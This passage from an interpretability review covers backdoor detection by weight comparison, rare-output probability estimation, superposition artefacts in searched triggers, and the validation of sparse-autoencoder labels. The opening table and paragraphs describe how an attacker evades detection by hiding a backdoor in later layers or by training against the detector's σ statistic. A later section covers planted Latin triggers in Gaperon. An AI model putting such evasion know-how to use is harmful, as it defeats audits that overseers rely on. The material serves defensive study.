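| Left layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left layers 0–5 unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left layers 0–12 unchanged, then filled them with noise or another model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the trigger's σ low | 0 of 8 |

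The method normally scans only layers 0 to 8, so an attacker can hide the signal in later layers. Filling the earlier layers with another model's changes destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but filling them with random noise of the same size did not damage it.

The attacker in the last row knows the formula for σ and adds it to the training objective as a penalty. The backdoor still worked on every test prompt, and accuracy on normal questions did not change. In all eight models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but a different token had the highest z overall. Reporting the top-ranked token from each place would therefore have included the trigger, though nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause.

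All the models have at most half a billion parameters and perform one artificial task. Training left their token embeddings unchanged. The method requires the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, which an auditor may not have. Khilar cites another method that does run the suspect model and detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. Khilar did not test the two methods side by side.

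Comparing weights is useful only for triggers added by fine-tuning. A neuron's response to "exmaple" developed during the original training, so there is no earlier trained model to compare against.

### How often will a trigger occur?

A successful search shows that a trigger exists, but not how often the model will encounter it. A researcher can count how often one known phrase appears in a large body of text, but that count leaves out every other input that has the same effect.

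Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this question for outputs. They specify a distribution of random prompts, choose a token t, and ask for the probability that t is the model's top prediction:

P = Pr[M(x) = t],

where x is a random prompt and M(x) is the token that the model ranks highest.

The researchers used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of prompt, such as hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and pieces of Python code. Each prompt contained 21 to 34 tokens. To find the true probabilities of output tokens, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts of each kind. They then selected 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

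The methods under test could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many random prompts, an output with a probability of one in 10 million has a 0.7% chance of appearing at least once, so plain sampling would almost always estimate its probability as zero.

#### Making the rare output common

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. If a prompt has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, each occurrence of the output counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

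Suppose 200 of 10,000 prompts from the new distribution produce the output, and each of those 200 was 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original. Each one counts as 0.00001, so the estimate is 200 × 0.00001 / 10,000, or one in 5 million.

Wu and Hilton use gradients to choose the new distribution. Their simpler method, ITGIS, handles each position in the prompt separately. It makes token v more likely at position i according to

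qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v) / T),

where sᵢ(v) is the average gradient estimate of how much v raises the score for the target output. T controls how far the new distribution can move from the original.

This can fail if tokens matter only in combination, for example if the model gives the output only when the last two tokens are the same. A second method, MHIS, takes a random walk through complete prompts and can keep such combinations together. At each step, it picks a position and uses the gradient to propose a new token, much as GCG does. A rule for accepting or rejecting proposals makes the walk visit each prompt in proportion to

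p(x) · exp(M_t(x) / T),

where M_t(x) is the model's raw score for the target. A prompt search can therefore help to estimate a probability, provided that the researcher can calculate how likely each prompt was in the original distribution.

#### Estimating without finding a trigger

Importance sampling still has to find prompts that produce the output. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability from the model's activations on ordinary prompts, even if none of those prompts produces the output.

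The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each prompt's activation vector into a part along a direction that favours the target output and a remainder. It then combines the first part from each prompt with the remainder from every other prompt. This produces 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors from 65,536 prompts, and QLD counts how many would produce the target output.

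Suppose the output requires both parts to be unusual. In 1,000 prompts, the first part is suitable twice and the second part three times, but never in the same prompt. The output never appears, so plain sampling estimates its probability as zero. Pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations, of which 2 × 3 = 6 produce the output, so the estimate becomes six in a million. This estimate is right only if the two parts vary independently.

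A simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's score is below the top score on each prompt. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the chance that the gap is zero.

#### Which estimates were best?

Wu and Hilton scored each method with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to known probabilities.

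Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD. The normal-distribution method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. ITGIS did best on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. MHIS did better on prompts of hexadecimal strings, and ITGIS did much better on Spanish prompts.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue activation extrapolation. A model could compute SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular string would be practically impossible, so importance sampling would fail. But the probability of that string would be easy to estimate because every string is about equally likely. A long password would also be practically impossible to find by search.

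#### When the search finds nothing

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused the same models and prompts. Importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the rarest outputs, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment hides part of this problem and requires true probabilities that an auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu therefore use a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero.

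Another proposed method searches over activations instead of text. It starts with activation vectors from ordinary prompts and keeps those that come closest to producing the output. It then makes slightly changed copies of them, keeps the closest again, and repeats this until the vectors produce the output. If one vector in ten is kept at each of six stages, the output's estimated probability is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

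On the one- and four-layer models, this method beat all the earlier ones when the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally. On the two-layer model, it tied with QLD. When the loss weighted underestimates more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone looking for dangerous outputs might accept this bias, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger.

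The true probabilities of the rarest outputs are uncertain. An output with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%.

Another weakness of methods that work on activations is that the vectors they create may not correspond to any text, as happened with the optimised BERT vectors that matched no word. Parulekar and Liu keep their vectors close to activations from real prompts, but cannot guarantee that a prompt exists for each one.

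The conditions in both studies are far from those in which people use language models. The largest model has four layers, and the prompts are random tokens drawn independently, without sentence structure. The rare event is always a single output token, whereas a harmful answer usually takes many tokens.

Neither study estimates how often a feature will activate. Their methods should also work for features, because whether a latent exceeds 10 is a yes-or-no property of a prompt, just like whether the model predicts a particular token. Importance sampling on ordinary text would also require a language model to supply the probability of each prompt.

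## What searched triggers reveal, and when they mislead

When a search finds an input that activates a feature more than any scanned text does, the input may show the rule the feature computes. A corpus scan mixes that rule with coincidences of the text, such as those that made one BERT neuron appear to have a different meaning in each corpus, and a search avoids these coincidences. But the high activation may instead come from overlaps between features, triggered by a combination that normal text never contains. In that case, the input is poor evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

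If the feature follows a rule, ordinary sentences that fit the rule should activate it too. If the prompt instead works through overlap, moving the prompt's key words into an ordinary sentence should remove most of the activation.

### Odd triggers that follow a rule

Cases where a search corrected a latent's label support the first reading. For example, historical names activated a latent labelled "recent celebrities". Those names are ordinary text, so it would be hard to call them an artefact.

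Misspellings that trigger a feature are evidence that it detects something below the level of whole words. "Exmaple" and "example" are tokenized differently, so a neuron that responds to both cannot just be detecting one vocabulary entry. Earlier layers have presumably combined the fragments into something close to the correct word. But the surrounding text might also explain part of the response, since in "(For exampl," the word "For" and the comma already suggest an example. Putting a nonsense word between "For" and the comma would test this, but nobody seems to have published the result.

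People and language models can easily miss such rules when they read top passages. In *automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post about a program that labels latents, 2 of 50 labels were wrong. One described a latent as detecting "short substrings", but the latent responds to tokens that end in "u".

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that a strange trigger can work through a model's ordinary mechanisms. It examines backdoors in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During the original training, the developers planted three-word Latin phrases that make the models switch from English to French or German.

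Lasnier and colleagues tested which attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, carry this effect. They ran each model on English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word of a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally carry the output language, they repeated the test without any trigger, using outputs from text in the target language.

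They then compared the top ten heads from each test with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. For two lists of ten, this means three to six heads appeared on both.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French continuations in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models.

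So a trigger can look arbitrary and still act through components with a normal function. However, training taught the models this trigger and could have connected it to the language heads. Models have probably not been trained to respond to a phrase like "example f.ie.", so the backdoor result does not establish how such a phrase works.

### How overlapping features can produce a false trigger

Because a model's feature directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition, activity in one feature leaks into the measurement of another. Suppose that the activations h are a sum of feature directions vᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by how active that feature is, aᵢ. Measuring feature j gives

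vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum covers all the other features. The first term is the feature's own activity and the sum is interference.

For example, suppose every overlap is 0.1 or −0.1 and every active feature has a value of 1. If an ordinary passage activates ten other features whose overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically around 0.3 in either direction. The model can remove it by subtracting 1 from the measurement and setting negative results to zero. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that this protection works only while the total interference stays small. If a search finds a prompt that activates 30 features with positive overlap, the interference is 3. After the subtraction, the feature has a value of 2, even though the property it represents is absent.

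Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small networks. Each network received evidence for k classes, compressed it into m numbers, and had to name the class with the most evidence. The compression forced the classes to overlap. In this setting, the most effective small change δ for moving the answer from class j to class k is

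δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The formula changes the evidence for unrelated classes as well, in proportion to how they overlap with the difference between the two directions.

An ordinary gradient attack found nearly the same changes without using the formula. The cosine similarity between the attack's changes and the formula's was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random changes.

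Attacks made for one network also worked on others, and their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. A trigger that works on two similar language models may therefore still be an artefact, because similar training can produce similar overlaps between features.

Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted patterns in image classifiers too, but their evidence does not cover language models. Unlike an image attack, a token search is limited to a fixed set of embeddings, which may not contain the necessary combination. No one appears to have measured how much of the activation on a prompt found by search comes from interference.

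Even if interference explains most of the activation, the prompt still reveals something about the model. Later layers receive the same value whatever produced it, so an attacker might be able to use the prompt, but it would not be a good basis for labeling the feature.

### How models process optimised prompts

If optimised prompts worked through a different mechanism from normal prompts, the model's activations might show it. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) looked for such a mechanism in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, using 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model that they trained on children's stories. They used GCG to replace normal prompts with strange ones that lead to nearly the same continuations.

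For the story model, "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." became a string that starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat". Tokens were removed from each prompt one at a time to measure how much the model's behaviour changed. Removing the string's final full stop caused a change of 16.2, and removing any other token caused a change of at most 2.8, so most of the string was filler. The original sentence also depended most on its full stop (14.8), but removing "Tom" still caused a change of 7.7.

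A probe could distinguish normal prompts from strange ones with high accuracy using just a few of the model's activations at the last token. To test whether the strange prompts depended on those activations, Melamed and colleagues set them to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. This changed the predictions more than zeroing random activations did, but in most layers the effect was about the same for normal and strange prompts.

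The results count against the idea that optimised prompts depend on a small set of dedicated activations. They don't rule out interference, which could come from unusual combinations of activations that normal prompts also use. The ablation tested individual activation values rather than directions that combine many of them. The prompts were also optimised to match an output rather than to activate a feature.

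In the instruction-tuned models, the two kinds of prompt led to similar internal predictions in the early and final layers but different ones in the middle layers. Researchers who search for triggers of middle-layer features therefore have the least reason to assume that their prompts behave like normal text.

### What older image studies found

Nguyen and colleagues noted the same problem earlier in image networks, where maximising one output can raise related ones even further. An image optimised for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, will probably activate "impala" strongly too, so it may not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest output.

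In 2021, Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted a unit's response to new images better after seeing natural images that activated it strongly than after seeing synthetic ones. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone can alter a network so that its feature visualizations are deceptive.

These studies are several years old and concern images, and there is no equivalent user study for text searches. The closest result for text is consistent with them. Labels based on triggers that De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated covered fewer of a latent's other passages than labels based on a corpus did.

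### What a feature detects and what it causes

An input that activates a feature does not show how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers often test this effect by steering, which means adding a multiple c of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that testing a feature's label at a single value of c can be misleading.

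One of their examples is a latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its top passages contain phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about its identity and collected 12 answers to each at every value of c.

| c | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

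If the label described the latent's effect, disclaimers should become rarer at negative values and stay common at positive ones. But they became rarer in both directions, and at +500 the model often wrote about contemplation and introspection instead.

The Qwen result is weak because most of the steered answers were repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers steered at +500 passed a check for repetition and word variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A latent in Gemma-2-2B gave clearer evidence. Steering it at −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. About 89% of the answers steered at −200 passed the same check.

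This shows that a label drawn from top passages can correctly describe when a latent is active but miss part of its effect. It doesn't show how common the problem is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen latents and found no other coherent case, partly because Qwen's text was already incoherent at the strengths where its style changed. The contemplative voice could also come from strong steering creating activations that no text produces, since a c of 500 is about a third of the average length of Qwen's residual stream at that layer.

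Setting a latent to zero is a milder test. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) zeroed latents of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the prompts that activated them most. They measured how much this changed the model's score for the output token each latent should promote most, then compared that change with the effect of removing another latent active at the same position.

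The chosen latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the chosen latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison latents. All the chosen latents promote a coherent group of tokens, but only about a quarter of Gemma's latents do. For the rest, it is less clear in advance which change in the output to look for.

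### Sentences written to refute a label

Researchers can also test a label with sentences chosen to prove it wrong. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, recommend negative examples close to the sentences a label covers. If a latent labelled "sport" responds only to tennis, a sentence about cooking leaves it inactive, which fits both "sport" and "tennis". A sentence about football also leaves it inactive, which refutes "sport". Ma and colleagues found that automatic labels tend to be too broad, an error that close negatives can expose.

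A language model can write such tests. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on latents that appear to detect reasoning. Like earlier studies, it chose candidates that are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. It tested the top 100 candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

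The first test needed no language model. They took tokens that strongly activate a latent, such as "Wait" or "Let", and inserted a few into text without reasoning. This was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. They measured each increase as

d = (mean with the tokens − mean without) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the activations, and counted 0.8 or more as a large effect.

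Tokens can have a large effect on a latent, as measured by Cohen's d, and still explain only a small part of its response to reasoning text. Suppose a latent averages 1 on ordinary text and 1.9 on ordinary text with the tokens added, with a standard deviation of 1. Then d is 0.9, a large effect. But if the latent averages 6 on reasoning text, the tokens account for less than a fifth of the difference between ordinary and reasoning text.

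For the remaining analysed latents, a language model proposed what each one detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first kind sounds like reasoning but contains none, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins "Okay, the biggest issue". The second kind paraphrases a top-activating reasoning passage to keep its meaning but lower the activation. None of the latents passed all the tests. The standard was strict, since a latent that detects reasoning in only some styles would fail it.

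Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders favour simple cues because of how they penalise activity. In a simplified model of an autoencoder, a penalty of λ shrinks every entry by λ/2 and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. Suppose that "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning also has a total length of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, at around 0.1 each. If λ/2 is 0.2, the entry for "wait" shrinks to 0.8, while about 95% of the others become zero. If real autoencoders behave similarly, a short trigger from a search may describe a latent better than a broader label based on its top passages.

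A readable test sentence is less likely than a string of odd tokens to activate a latent through interference. A language model can write such sentences, but it can only test explanations it generates, and its texts are often weaker triggers than searched prompts, as GPT-4o's were in the benchmark by Graham and colleagues. A program could combine the two methods by using search to suggest labels and a language model to test them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) have already built an agent for the testing step, which writes several explanations for each latent, designs experiments to test them, and revises them.

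A good label does not prove that the latent reflects something the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an interpretability score of 0.87 for random baselines, close to the 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

### Checking one trigger

The following example, with invented values, shows how a researcher could check a single trigger. A latent has the label "oven temperatures in recipes", and its best passage in a corpus scan has an activation of 12. A search finds the prompt "plaza Thursday kiln fired to cone 6", which reaches 14. (Potters use small cones to measure the heat in a kiln, and "cone 6" is a firing level.)

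She first repeats the search from 20 random starting prompts. Eleven runs end with words about cooking, seven with words about pottery, and two get stuck at low activations. The pottery trigger is therefore not a one-off, but interference could still explain it, because several searches may find the same overlap. Nguyen and colleagues note that image searches from different random starts often converge on similar results, so she also tries another search algorithm and other prompt lengths.

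Next, she removes one word at a time. (In practice, she would remove one token at a time, but here each word stands for one token.)

| Word removed | Activation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| plaza | 13.6 | 0.4 |
| Thursday | 13.9 | 0.1 |
| kiln | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| fired | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| to | 12.8 | 1.2 |
| cone | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

"Plaza" and "Thursday" are filler, and "kiln fired to cone 6" reaches an activation of 13.3 on its own. Interference would be more likely if every word had mattered a little and no short phrase had kept most of the activation, although a latent for a broad topic can behave the same way. She also removes words in pairs, in case either of two words is enough by itself.

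She then has a language model write natural sentences around the remaining phrase, without showing it any activations:

- Twenty sentences about firing pottery, such as "We glazed the bowls and fired them to cone 6", have an average activation of 9.5.
- Twenty that use the words in other senses, such as "The ice cream cone cost 6 euros", average 0.3.
- Twenty that mention a kiln but no heat, such as "The museum bought a Roman kiln", average 1.1.

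These results support a broader label, such as "heating something in an oven or kiln to a set level". If the pottery sentences had averaged 0.5, the activation would have depended on details of the searched prompt, and she would have had no good reason to change the label.

She counts "to cone 6" in an indexed corpus of 380 billion tokens to learn how rare the trigger is, and finds 3,800 occurrences, or one per 100 million tokens. A scan of 3.1 million tokens would have a 3% chance of containing it, which explains why the top passages did not include it. She also counts variants such as "to cone 5" and "to cone 10", since the latent probably responds to those too. Then she runs the model on 200 of the passages she found, which are real text, so a high activation on them cannot be due to an unnatural prompt. A count of zero would not have proved that the trigger was an artefact, because a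 backdoor's password may also be absent from the corpus.

Finally, she sets the latent to zero to see whether the output changes. After recipe text such as "Bake at 200 degrees, then leave to", this lowers the score for "cool" by 1.8. After "Fire to cone 6, then leave to", it lowers the score by 1.5, while zeroing a comparison latent that is active at the same position lowers it by only 0.1. The latent therefore has a similar effect in both settings. If the score had fallen only in the recipes, the broader label would still describe what the latent detects, but not its effect on the output.

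If removing a latent changes nothing, other latents may be compensating. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three Qwen latents they could suppress individually without damaging the model's recipes or its instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless placeholder codes. Suppressing five other sets of three latents produced no such codes in 360 answers.

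Repeating the final test on many latents will also produce some apparent effects by chance. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 latents with no effect would appear to have one. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes a test that limits the share of false findings across many latents. The test compares the model's output with and without each latent, and it remains valid even if the researcher decides during the experiment when to stop collecting data.
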